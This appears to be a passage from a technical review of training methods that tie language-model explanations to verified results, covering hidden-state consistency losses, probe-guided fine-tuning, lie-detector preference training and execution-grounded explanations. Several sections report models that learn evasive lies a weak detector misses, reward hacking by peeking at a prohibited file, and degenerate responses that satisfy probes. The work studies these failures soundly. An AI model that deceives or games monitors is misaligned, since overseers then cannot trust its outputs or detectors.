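The other possibility was that the consistency loss had too little weight. To test this, Ananthula and Kumarappan trained the pretrained model once at each of six values of λ_cons: 1, 5, 25, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The heads were perfect in every run. Text overlap stayed between 0.200 and 0.219, and the accuracy of the prose varied between 20% and 30% with no trend. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each came from twenty explanations. In that case, the best and worst runs differ by two explanations.

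### Where the gradient goes

Ananthula and Kumarappan explain these results by saying that only the language-modelling loss has a gradient path to the words. This is true in a narrow sense. Each hidden state *h* in the last layer feeds both the output layer, with its weights *W*, and the consistency head. The gradient of L_cons enters through the head and never passes through the word probabilities, so it doesn't change *W* by that route. (It can reach *W* by another. Some models, GPT-2 among them, are *tied*, which means, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains, that a single matrix both represents the input words and scores the output words.)

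But the gradient also flows down into the layers that computed *h*, and the word probabilities depend on those layers too. Let η be the size of a training step. After one step of ordinary gradient descent on the consistency loss, the log-probability of a word *w* changes by approximately

Δ log P(*w*) ≈ −η λ_cons ⟨∇ log P(*w*), ∇L_cons⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The sum is zero only if the gradients involve different weights or the products happen to cancel. Here the gradients share every layer below the top, so a hidden-state loss will generally change word probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used this kind of analysis to study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes out their one-step formula.

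The formula doesn't settle whether the change helps. For selection sort, the gap between the log-probabilities of a matching word such as "minimum" and a mismatching one such as "sum" changes by

−η λ_cons ⟨∇ log P("minimum") − ∇ log P("sum"), ∇L_cons⟩

L_cons contains no information about which of these words matches the result, so this quantity can have either sign. It might tend to be positive in a pretrained model, because hidden states that represent sorting already make words about sorting more likely. Some hidden-state losses have changed what models write, but this tendency would depend on what the model had already learned. The language-modelling loss, by contrast, always raises the probability of the words in the reference text.

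The code experiment suggests that the consistency loss did affect the text for a while. After the first epoch of the run with the standard tokenizer, about 20% of the four-token sequences in the pretrained model's explanations were repetitions, compared with none without the loss. The repetition had disappeared by the fifth epoch. This is a single seed, but it fits the formula better than it fits the claim that the loss cannot affect the text. The early effect was to make the prose more repetitive, which is unrelated to whether the explanations match the model's output.

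### A direction the output layer ignores

The hidden states can come to satisfy the head's objective while the words stay wrong. Suppose, for example, that a hidden state consists of two numbers, *h* = (*h*₁, *h*₂), and the vocabulary has two words, "sum" and "minimum". The output layer gives "sum" the score *h*₁ and "minimum" the score −*h*₁, and doesn't use *h*₂. At *h* = (1, 0), the model writes "sum" with probability 88%.

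The code is selection sort, so the head should predict O(n²), not O(n). Suppose it gives O(n²) the score *h*₂ and O(n) the score −*h*₂. At the hidden state (1, 0), it assigns each a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Training can move the hidden state to (1, 3). The head then gives O(n²) a probability of 99.75% and the loss falls to 0.0025, but the probability of "sum" is still 88%.

In a real model, the head and the output layer may use the same components of the hidden state. Suppose the head gives O(n²) the score *h*₂ − *h*₁ and O(n) the opposite. The consistency loss then raises *h*₂ and lowers *h*₁, which makes "minimum" more likely. Ananthula and Kumarappan say the consistency loss has no such influence on the text, but here it does, and it happens to be in the right direction. But if the reference explanation says "sum", the language-modelling loss pushes *h*₁ back up. Both losses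 can be low at (1, 4), where the head is again 99.75% sure of O(n²) and "sum" again has 88%. Training tends towards such a point because increasing *h*₂ lowers the consistency loss without raising the language-modelling loss. If the reference explanation had said "minimum", both losses would have pushed *h*₁ down.

Real output layers do have directions like *h*₂. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the output layer of GPT-2 Small barely responds to about a dozen of the 768 directions in its hidden states. Some of the model's neurons write almost only to these directions. They affect the output indirectly, because the model rescales each hidden state before the output layer, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks all the others. This makes the model less confident but rarely changes which word it ranks first. *The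 Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that any direction that raises the scores of all words equally is another example, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. As its title indicates, directions with only a weak effect on the scores can still be important.

Estimates of how much of the hidden-state space these directions occupy vary widely. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86–94% of the space has no visible effect on a model's output, far more than a dozen directions in 768. A head may not need a direction that the output layer ignores completely, because it can multiply a small component by large weights and produce a confident prediction, even when that component hardly affects the words.

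Information that the output layer ignores can still matter if later layers use it. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) took the 5% of directions to which the output layer responds least and, in four layers of a model, shuffled those components among the positions of a text. When given passages that contradict well-known facts, Qwen3-8B favoured the passage's answer 88% of the time before the shuffling and 22% after it. Its accuracy on factual questions without a passage hardly changed. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell less, from 83% to 65%. So a consistency loss on a middle layer, unlike one on the last, could influence later words even through directions that the output layer ignores.

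One variant of the code experiment shows this kind of hidden transfer. Ananthula and Kumarappan restricted attention so that the claims could draw only on the explanation's positions, not on the code. The prose was wrong in all 20 explanations they reviewed. Yet in a version with three properties, the model's structured claims were 80% accurate by automatic scoring. The manual review found only 7 of 20 correct. Because the prose described other functions, the correct claims probably relied on information that the explanation's hidden states had collected from the code.

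When a model writes the wrong word, the right one may be a close second in probability. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested six models on tracking a variable's value through Python programs. When a model predicted the wrong value, the value a probe recovered was often the model's second choice. In such cases, a small change to the word probabilities in the right direction could correct the output.

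### What a larger weight can do

The gradient of the consistency loss with respect to the head's scores is *p* − *e*, in the earlier notation. Its entry for the correct result is that result's probability minus one, so the training signal shrinks as that probability approaches one. The table gives the absolute value of this entry times λ_cons.

| Probability of the correct result | Loss | Signal with λ_cons = 1 | Signal with λ_cons = 10,000 |
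|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 99.9961% | 0.000039 | 0.000039 | 0.39 |

The last row corresponds to the final loss in the run with λ_cons = 1. A larger weight drives the loss lower. The final losses for weights of 1, 5 and 25 were 0.000039, 0.000007 and 0.000001, which come to 0.000039, 0.000035 and 0.000025 when multiplied by their weights. So increasing the weight 25-fold left the signal at the end of training no stronger than before. Ananthula and Kumarappan say that a larger weight merely multiplies a gradient that has already vanished. That isn't quite right, since 10,000 times the gradient in the last row would be 0.39, which is far from negligible.

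The loss can also get this low without much change in the model's hidden states. If those states already distinguish the 19 templates, training can make the head's predictions nearly certain by adjusting and enlarging the head's weights.

A large λ_cons can have an effect before the head is certain. The experiment used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a λ_cons of 10,000 doesn't make the steps 10,000 times larger, but it does make their direction depend almost entirely on the consistency loss. (For the related optimizer Adam, *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) notes that this rescaling enters the inner product between the two gradients, so it can also alter the effect on the words.) But the heads reached perfect accuracy within the first epoch. With batches of 32, as in the other code runs, an epoch is about 94 steps, and almost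 1,800 more followed in which the language-modelling loss was nearly the only influence. The sweep reports the text only at the end of training, so it shows that no beneficial effect survived, but not how the consistency loss affected the text early on.

Saturation also happens only with easy labels. In the Go experiment, the head's accuracy never exceeded 81%, so its gradient would have continued throughout training and λ_cons would have mattered for longer, but the gradient still wouldn't have favoured matching words.

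### What the model learned to write

Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge that they trained the language-modelling part on code paired with mismatched explanations. The gradient of that loss has the same form, *p* − *e*, but the vectors now have one entry per word, and *e* is 1 for the reference word and 0 for every other word. Suppose the model gives "minimum" a probability of 80% and "sum" 10%, and the mismatched explanation contains "sum". The gradient is 0.8 for "minimum" and −0.9 for "sum", so training makes the correct word less likely and the wrong one more likely. This continues until the model gives the wrong explanation a high probability and writes it.

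The model evidently learned to predict its training text. The final language-modelling loss was about 0.062 throughout the sweep, or a probability of around 94% for a typical token. A model whose explanations matched its verified output would have scored worse on this objective.

Ananthula and Kumarappan reply that their conclusion still holds, because even a weight of 10,000 on the consistency loss could not move the text back towards the verified claims. That result shows that the loss failed to overcome direct training in the opposite direction, but not what it would do if the reference explanations were correct, or too few to determine what the model writes. The comparison between pretrained and from-scratch models has the same flaw, since a more capable model can learn mismatched explanations just as well as a less capable one.

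It is also unclear which texts the heads received. They predicted the code's properties with 98.6% accuracy, but when the experimenters swapped in a different explanation, the predictions almost always followed it. A head that follows the words should get the code's properties wrong whenever the words describe another function. Quite different experiments could produce both results. For example, the heads may have trained on matching explanations while the language-modelling loss used mismatched ones, or each function may always have come with the same wrong explanation.

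*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) compared matched and mismatched training text, though without a consistency loss. The study trained GPT-2-size models to solve synthetic math word problems by writing a series of steps, or *trace*, followed by an answer. A program checked that each step used the right quantities and got the arithmetic right. One model trained on correct traces, and another on traces swapped in from unrelated problems. On problems with 15 operations, the hardest in training, the first model gave a correct answer with a valid trace 98.3% of the time. The second never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, mostly the short ones. A model trained to answer without a trace got 88% right. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found the same pattern with mazes, where models trained on swapped traces wrote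 no valid ones but still solved about as many familiar mazes as models trained on correct traces. In these experiments, mismatched training text alone was enough to make a model's writing irrelevant to the problem, so the wrong prose in the code experiment can be explained without any special property of hidden-state losses.

The missing experiment would be easy to run because Ananthula and Kumarappan's templates generate true explanations as well as mismatched ones. One group of models would train on the true explanations and another on the mismatched ones, each with and without the consistency loss, over several seeds. If the models trained on true explanations described functions correctly even without the loss, the published failure would be due to the data.

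That is the likely outcome, and it would leave the consistency loss little to improve. A more sensitive test would use a mixture in which each function appears half the time with its true explanation and half the time with a mismatched one. A model trained only to predict this text should, when sampled, write the true explanation about half the time. If adding the consistency loss reliably raised that share, the loss would be having a useful effect on the text. Comparison with a head trained on random labels would show whether the increase depended on the verifier's results or whether any extra loss would have produced it.

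The test functions should come from new templates, and some should be harder than those in training. Puduppully and colleagues found that even their model trained on correct traces became unreliable on longer problems. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid traces.

### A loss that does reach the words

Ananthula and Kumarappan also tried a *surface bottleneck*, in which the head reads the model's word probabilities at each position of the explanation in place of its hidden states. This loss does have a direct gradient path to the words. If *q* is the probability of a word at some position, and *c* is the gradient that the head sends back to that probability, the gradient on the word's score is

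*q*(*c* − *c̄*)

where *c̄* is the average of *c* over all words, weighted by their probabilities. Training therefore lowers the scores of words with above-average *c* and raises those of words below it. In principle, this could make "minimum" more likely than "sum".

The prose was still wrong in all 20 explanations reviewed, although in the version with three properties all 20 sets of structured claims were right. These runs used the faulty word-level tokenizer, and Ananthula and Kumarappan did not repeat them with the standard one, so the evidence about the prose is weaker than in the main experiment. The language-modelling loss was still teaching mismatched explanations, and the better the model learned them, the less the surface loss could change them. When the model is nearly certain of a word, *c̄* is almost equal to that word's *c*, and every other word has a *q* close to zero, so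 the surface loss's gradient nearly disappears. With two words at 50% each, the gradient is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At 94% and 6%, it is proportional to 0.056.

The head also learned little. It averaged 55.0% with twelve properties, about the same as heads trained on random labels. It reached 69.7% with three properties, but its predictions did not follow the explanations when they were swapped.

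Training without the language-modelling loss on the explanation removed the opposing pressure, but the model then wrote no readable text. The head's accuracy still rose to 80.8% with three properties. The head learns which word probabilities indicate which result, so those probabilities can become informative to it without forming a readable explanation. The surface loss also acts on probabilities computed along a supplied text. To score an explanation the model has written itself, developers need a different kind of training, such as the policy gradients used in reinforcement learning.

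## When a loss on hidden states does change the text

Other researchers have changed what models write by backpropagating through a probe. They targeted honesty, harmful requests and toxicity, and none of them trained explanations to match a verifier's result. Their experiments are still relevant to Ananthula and Kumarappan's claim that a loss on hidden states "has no lever on generation", because the gradient also affects the text indirectly, through layers that the probe and the output layer share. The effects may differ in size for explanations, because a matching explanation has to agree with a different result for each input, while honesty is one property that any response can have or lack.

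### Probe-guided fine-tuning

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers from Zurich and Tübingen used probes as the only training signal for the behaviour they wanted. They first fitted a probe to the hidden states of responses labelled honest or dishonest (in other runs, harmless or harmful). For a token with hidden state *h*, a linear probe computes a score *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*, and a positive score means "dishonest".

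At each training step, the model writes responses to 16 prompts, so the training is on-policy. The probe scores every token of those responses, and each token contributes a *hinge loss*:

max(0, 1 + *z*)

A token with a score of 0.5 has a loss of 1.5. A token at −0.4 still has a loss of 0.6, although the probe already classifies it as honest. The loss reaches zero at −1, so training pushes each token's score past the boundary by a fixed margin. With *N* tokens in the batch, the gradient on a token's hidden state is *w*/*N* while its score is above −1 and zero once it falls below.

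The second part of the loss is a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from the original model's. The researchers computed it on ordinary instructions unrelated to lying or harm, to preserve the model's other abilities.

The KL penalty acts directly on word probabilities, but it pushes them toward their original values. Any change in behaviour must therefore come from the probe loss, which acts through the shared layers.

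After each step, the researchers either left the probe as it was (*frozen*) or trained it further (*continuously updated*). To update it, they ran the original labelled responses through the changed model and fitted the probe to the new hidden states.

### Frozen and refitted probes

They compared frozen and updated probes only on harmful requests, using two models that would normally comply: Mistral 7B, whose developers had not trained it to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The table gives scores on 40 held-out requests, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully usable harmful content).

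| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Fitted from scratch at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with most requests. These probes had some effect, especially on Llama, but most of the improvement depended on refitting. Refitting from the old probe worked about as well as starting afresh, so fitting the probe to the model's current hidden states seems to be what matters.

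A likely reason is that the labelled responses never change. After every step, the refitted probe uses whatever now separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones, and the model's next responses have to fall on the harmless side. As long as the two kinds of text remain distinguishable, as they did here, the most direct way to stay on the harmless side of each new probe is to write something different.

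The models often wrote poor responses instead. At most 1% of the responses from the selected models trained with continuously updated probes were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses appeared to comply but contained only placeholders, and many, particularly from Mistral, degenerated into repetition. The probe defined which hidden states to avoid but not what a good response would be. A probe for mismatched explanations could have the same weakness, since an explanation can stop contradicting the verified output by becoming vague.

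The change was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness score of the Llama model trained with 16 continuously updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary safety-trained Llama's score rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. If the same holds for explanations, developers would have to apply the probe loss last or keep using it during later training.

### Honesty under pressure

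The honesty runs used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, with continuously updated probes on 16 of its layers. The researchers tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a plain question about a fact with its later answer under pressure to say otherwise. The later answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the first.

| Detector used in training | Share of honest answers |
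|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47% |
| Linear probe | 63% |
| 16 non-linear probes | 70% |
| 16 linear probes | 75% |

The model kept at least 95% of its average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and its responses remained coherent. One prompt demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed documents. After training with 16 non-linear probes, it objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. (It also quoted a "Harvard paleontologist", David Fastovsky, who in fact taught at the University of Rhode Island. MASK measures whether answers agree with the model's stated beliefs, not whether they are true.)

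These percentages probably overstate the gain somewhat, because the researchers chose the best of 24 to 30 checkpoints using scores on the same 100 prompts. Chance alone would typically move a score by about five points. Still, selection is unlikely to explain all of a 16 to 28 point rise. The training prompts also came from a different dataset, so the model had not simply learned how to answer MASK.

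MASK honesty is the closest of these targets to a matching explanation, because both compare what a model writes with a reference obtained separately.

Dishonesty also remained decodable. The researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured their *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a random dishonest example higher than a random honest one. On examples like those used to fit the probes, AUROC was 0.99 before training and 0.98–0.99 after. Behaviour improved on MASK even though such probes did not work well there, with an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69–0.72 after.

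A refitted probe can't show that the representation itself stayed the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that refitting mixes changes in the hidden states with changes in the probe. A change in the probe's direction doesn't reliably show that the representation changed, either. In the harmfulness runs, the updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees, but probes can differ almost as much when the model hasn't changed. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared probes fitted to different samples of the same data from a single, unchanged model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees.

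### The same probe as a reward or a label

Developers can also use a probe's score without backpropagating through the probe, either as the reward in reinforcement learning or to decide which of two responses training should favour. This is a token-level objective because the gradient goes through the word probabilities, even though the score comes from hidden states.

Wehner and Fritz tried both methods on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, and measured how often it replied toxically to toxic comments. In the supervised runs, they trained the model to imitate 10,000 toxic comments and penalized it whenever a frozen probe detected toxicity in its averaged hidden states. In the preference runs, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and training raised the probability of the reply the probe rated least toxic relative to the one it rated most toxic.

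| Training | Toxic replies before | Toxic replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no penalty | 22% | 38% |
| Supervised, with probe penalty | 22% | 35% |
| Preferences, labelled by one probe | 23% | 14% |
| Preferences, labelled by ten probes | 23% | 15% |
| Preferences, labelled by a text classifier | 23% | 11% |

Each rate comes from 100 replies and a single seed, so the probe penalty prevented about three toxic replies. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 brought no steady improvement. The rate varied between 32% and 37% when ten probes took turns, and between 36% and 42% when their scores were averaged. Increasing λ_cons in the code experiment was similarly ineffective.

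Other differences could explain the gap between the supervised and preference runs, so the gap does not show that the gradient has to pass through the words. Only the supervised runs taught the model to write toxic comments. The supervised penalty also acted on supplied text, while the preference pairs came from replies the original model had written.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) is a closer comparison. In its reinforcement-learning task, a model could earn the reward by peeking at a prohibited file. The study added a score from the model's hidden states to the reward in three ways: as a plain number, with gradients flowing through the score, and as a number computed from a frozen copy of the original model. All three cut peeking to at most 0.4%. The model solved the task honestly 48–60% of the time when the score came from its own current hidden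 states, and 71% when it came from the frozen copy. So the model improved with or without backpropagation through the score.

When a probe reads hidden states from a frozen *copy* of the model, both the probe and the copy stay fixed, and the copy processes the text that the trained model has written. The score can then change only if the text changes. The frozen probes that failed in probe-guided fine-tuning instead read the hidden states of a model that was changing.

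In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy in this way to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. One pair of probes found doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each one, and a second pair of probes graded its retractions and corrections. The reward was that grade multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance.

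The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted, while 35 came from inserting its corrections into the answer as it was being written, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The relevant figure for training is the modest 10-point reduction. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not achieve this reduction by saying less. The reward applied only to corrections written in a separate context, so some of the benefit carried over to ordinary answers.

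Prasad and colleagues also generated 256 candidate corrections for each false claim and selected one, either by probe score or by the model's own written rating. Selecting by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The model's hidden states therefore contained information about quality that its written ratings didn't reflect, and a reward can use that information. This information matters less for explanations with a verifier, because the verifier already supplies a reliable result. It could still help with what the verifier doesn't check, such as whether a sentence of prose means the same as the verified claim.

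### How good the detector has to be

A model can also learn to satisfy the detector without changing the behaviour the detector is meant to measure. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when this happens. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer, and simulated human labellers who preferred a lie unless a lie detector exposed it. The simulated labellers chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie 5% of the time. The detector was a probe on a middle layer, and Cundy and Gleave used it only to produce these labels.

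They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the labels with two algorithms, DPO and GRPO. DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers. With GRPO, which is on-policy, the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training reinforces those that score above average.

| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
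|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the outcome switched abruptly from mostly honest to mostly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty brought GRPO's deception rate towards zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

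Letting the model explore its own answers made the result worse when the detector was weak, because the labels still rewarded lies that the detector missed. This complicates the case for on-policy training. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, strong regularization towards an honest model, and monitoring that is not used for labelling.

In 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues used deception probes in reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiers. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, their outcomes also depended on detector quality, the training algorithm and regularization strength.

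### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some people who work on AI safety think developers should never train on such signals. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. The main objection is that a lie detector provides independent evidence about a model only if it played no part in training. After developers train a model until the detector's score is low, a low score can no longer distinguish an honest model from a dishonest one that the detector misses.

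In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked a small model whether a goal followed from a set of logical rules, and deliberately rewarded it for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof. When the reward was high enough, the model learned to give that answer when it was false. A probe fitted before this training and left untouched could still read the right answer from the model's hidden states.

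Supporters of research on these methods reply that all training relies on imperfect measures of what developers want, and that some aims, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, are easier to specify inside the model than in its text. Goodfire, the company behind the experiment on false claims, promotes "intentional design", in which developers use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* is more guarded. It compares the approach to human social instincts such as compassion, which often go wrong, and describes one version as a "not-obviously-doomed research direction".

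Experiments so far give this side some support. Dishonesty and harmfulness remained decodable after probe-guided fine-tuning, and keeping probes out of training doesn't guarantee that they will keep working. When Wehner and Fritz trained on labels from a text classifier, newly fitted toxicity probes reached an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.93 after training on labels from one probe and 0.99 after training on labels from ten. That result comes from one seed, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right.

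The evidence is still thin. Probe-guided fine-tuning lasted at most 50 steps, and the tests of decodability required new labelled examples, which developers may not have for subtler kinds of deception. When the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after every step, harmfulness became harder to decode from some later layers. Even some supporters of this research worry about this effect of refitting, which trains the model against a whole family of probes rather than one. But the method needed refitting to work in the harmfulness experiments.

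The objection is weaker for matching explanations than for faithful ones. Developers can check a match by comparing the text with the verifier's result, so they don't need to keep a probe for testing. Hidden states are among the few sources of evidence for faithfulness, so a developer who trains on one internal signal would need to reserve others for testing.

### What differed from the code experiment

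Probe-guided fine-tuning changed the text, but in the code experiment the text was still wrong after training with the consistency loss. The two experiments differ in several ways, and researchers have tested few of these differences separately.

| Possible reason | Code experiment | Probe-guided fine-tuning | Tested in isolation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the probe reads | Supplied explanations | Responses the model has just written | No |
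| Updates to the probe | At every step | None, or after every step | Yes, for harmfulness only |
| What the probe detects | Properties of the code | Honesty or harmfulness of the response | No |
| Opposing text loss | Yes, on mismatched explanations | No | No |
| Form of the loss | Cross-entropy | Hinge | Yes, on Mistral, with little difference |

Refitting the probe during training can't explain the different outcomes by itself, because Ananthula and Kumarappan's consistency head was also trained throughout. But the head and the model were trained to reduce the same loss, and within an epoch there was almost nothing left to correct. In probe-guided fine-tuning, the probe and the model have conflicting objectives. The probe learns to separate dishonest text from honest text, while the model learns to produce text that the probe classes as honest. Each refit can therefore renew a training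 signal that would otherwise fade.

The opposing text loss is probably the most important difference, since the code experiment explicitly taught the model the wrong explanations. Wehner and Fritz's supervised runs also combined a probe penalty with training text that opposed it, and the penalty had little effect. But those runs also used a frozen probe and supplied text, so they don't isolate the cause. A direct test would repeat probe-guided fine-tuning with an added loss on dishonest reference answers.

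Training on on-policy text should help in principle, because the loss then acts on the hidden states that occur when the model generates its own text. With supplied text, a model could learn hidden states that satisfy the probe on that text but seldom arise in its own generations. Cundy and Gleave's comparison of GRPO and DPO doesn't settle whether on-policy text helps here, because neither algorithm backpropagated through the detector.

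The remaining difference is what the probe detects. In the code experiment, the correct label depended only on the code, so the head could succeed without any change to the prose. An honesty probe responds to a property of the response itself. The equivalent for explanations would be a probe that takes the code and the verified output and distinguishes matching explanations from mismatched ones. Ananthula and Kumarappan's templates could supply labelled examples of both. The model could then train on its own explanations, with the probe refitted after each step. None of these studies tried this.

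## Training the explanation's words by imitation and by reward

Token-level objectives, unlike hidden-state losses, act directly on the probabilities of an explanation's words. Developers can supply explanations for the model to imitate, or let the model write its own and reward the good ones.

### What imitation can teach

Suppose a model has received a prompt *x* and given an answer *y*, and the reference explanation consists of the tokens *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. The imitation loss is

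L_expl = −Σₖ log P(*u*ₖ | *x*, *y*, *u*₁ … *u*ₖ₋₁)

The sum covers only the explanation's tokens. The answer serves as context, and training doesn't directly raise or lower its probability.

The imitation loss is lowest when the model's word probabilities equal the frequencies of the words in the references. If nine in ten references for sorting functions describe sorting, a model that fits them well will describe sorting about nine times in ten. Any comparison with the verifier's result has to happen before training, when developers write or select the references. The model may generalize to new inputs, but the loss doesn't train it to write a kind of explanation that the references never contain.

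For faithful explanations, good references are hard to get because they depend on the particular model. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built them from the model's own behaviour. They used Tulu-2, an instruction-following model, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Given the sentence "I hate waking up early", the model labels the sentiment as negative. To find the word that mattered most, they blanked out each word in turn and measured how far the probability of the original label *ŷ* fell:

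I(*w*) = P(*ŷ* | *x*) − P(*ŷ* | *x* without *w*)

If removing "hate" lowered the probability of "negative" from 95% to 40%, the influence of "hate" would be 0.55. Each reference explanation centers on the word with the largest influence. In one format, the model names that word. In another, it repeats the sentence with the word blanked out. In a third, it flips the label by changing a single word, such as "hate" to "love".

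To test an explanation, the researchers edited the sentence based on the explanation and gave it back to the model. The explanation passed if the model's label changed. The table shows the pass rates on Sentiment140, a dataset of social media posts.

| Model and format | Before training | References | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, names the word | 12.0% | 34.2% | 30.0% |
| 7B, blanks it out | 10.2% | 34.2% | 27.1% |
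| 7B, changes one word | 17.3% | 33.1% | 24.1% |
| 13B, names the word | 14.0% | 30.4% | 25.5% |
| 13B, blanks it out | 11.0% | 30.4% | 20.4% |
| 13B, changes one word | 30.3% | 43.5% | 59.5% |

Most of the references themselves fail the test, presumably because removing one word often isn't enough to change a label. The trained models did better than before training but usually worse than their references. The 13B model's word changes were an exception, possibly because the model learned what the successful references had in common. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the scores exclude explanations that broke the format.

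Across all three datasets, training raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 comparisons. In most cases, training on correct labels without explanations had little effect on the pass rate or lowered it. A model trained to name influential words in social media posts also improved by 7.2 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points on news topics. On news it named "Iraq" and "Google", so it hadn't simply memorized emotional words. The other two formats transferred poorly to new tasks.

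Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy from the training, but the 13B model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% when it was trained to name words. A model that has become less confident in its labels will probably change them more readily whichever word is removed, which would raise the pass rate without improving the explanations. Blanking out random words before and after training would show how large this effect is. It is less likely to explain the gains on Sentiment140, where accuracy rose in five of the six models trained on explanations and fell only in the 7B model trained to change one word, from 73.7% to 70.0%.

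References can also come from inside the model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used interpretability tools to establish what a model's internal features represent and which input tokens influence its output, then trained models to describe these findings in words. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for some generalization to new questions. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even a much more capable one. This suggests that the models drew on their own internal states, not just general knowledge of how language models behave.

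### Explanations narrated from program traces

When the explanation is about a program, developers can get reference explanations by running the program. *Think Like You Execute* (Thakur, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), an IBM Research project, used this method to produce 54,000 checked explanations of Python code.

The pipeline first needs working code. For each problem, a language model writes five solutions and 25 tests, any of which may be wrong. The pipeline runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass the same tests. Each group's score is its size times the number of tests it passes, so four solutions that all pass the same 18 tests score 72, while a lone solution that passes five tests scores 5. On problems with known answers, 96.9% of solutions from groups scoring above 60 were correct, compared with 6.1% from groups scoring below 15.

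A tracing tool then records each line the chosen program executes and each change to its variables, and a language model rewrites this record as prose. In one example, the program searches the list [1, 3, 5, 4, 2] for its peak. Without the trace, a model wrote that the program compares the middle element with the one before it and moves right. The program actually compares it with the one after it and moves left, and the narrated trace describes both steps correctly.

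The pipeline also checks each sentence of the narration by extracting its variable names, values and control-flow words and looking for them in the nearby part of the trace. It also compares the stated input and output with the real ones. About 30% of the samples failed. Such checks could still miss a sentence that combines the right names and values in the wrong way.

Thakur and colleagues compared several kinds of training data on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The table shows how often the model, after training on each kind, correctly predicted what a program would return.

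| Training data | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Questions and answers without explanations | 52.7% |
| Explanations written without traces, selected by a judge model | 59.3% |
| Narrated traces of code from one solution and one test | 62.1% |
| Narrated traces of code selected by agreement | 68.2% |

Of the 8.9-point gain over the judged explanations, 6.1 points appear between the two versions that both use traces, and the paper attributes that difference to better code. It still concludes that grounding explanations in execution matters most. None of these runs trained on narrations that had failed the check, so the comparison doesn't show what the checking contributed.

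The scores also measure answers, and the evidence about the explanations is much weaker. After training, the internal consistency of the model's explanations predicted the correctness of its answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.567, up from 0.502 before training. The explanations also used a far greater variety of variable names, values and control-flow words, but false explanations can contain many of these too.

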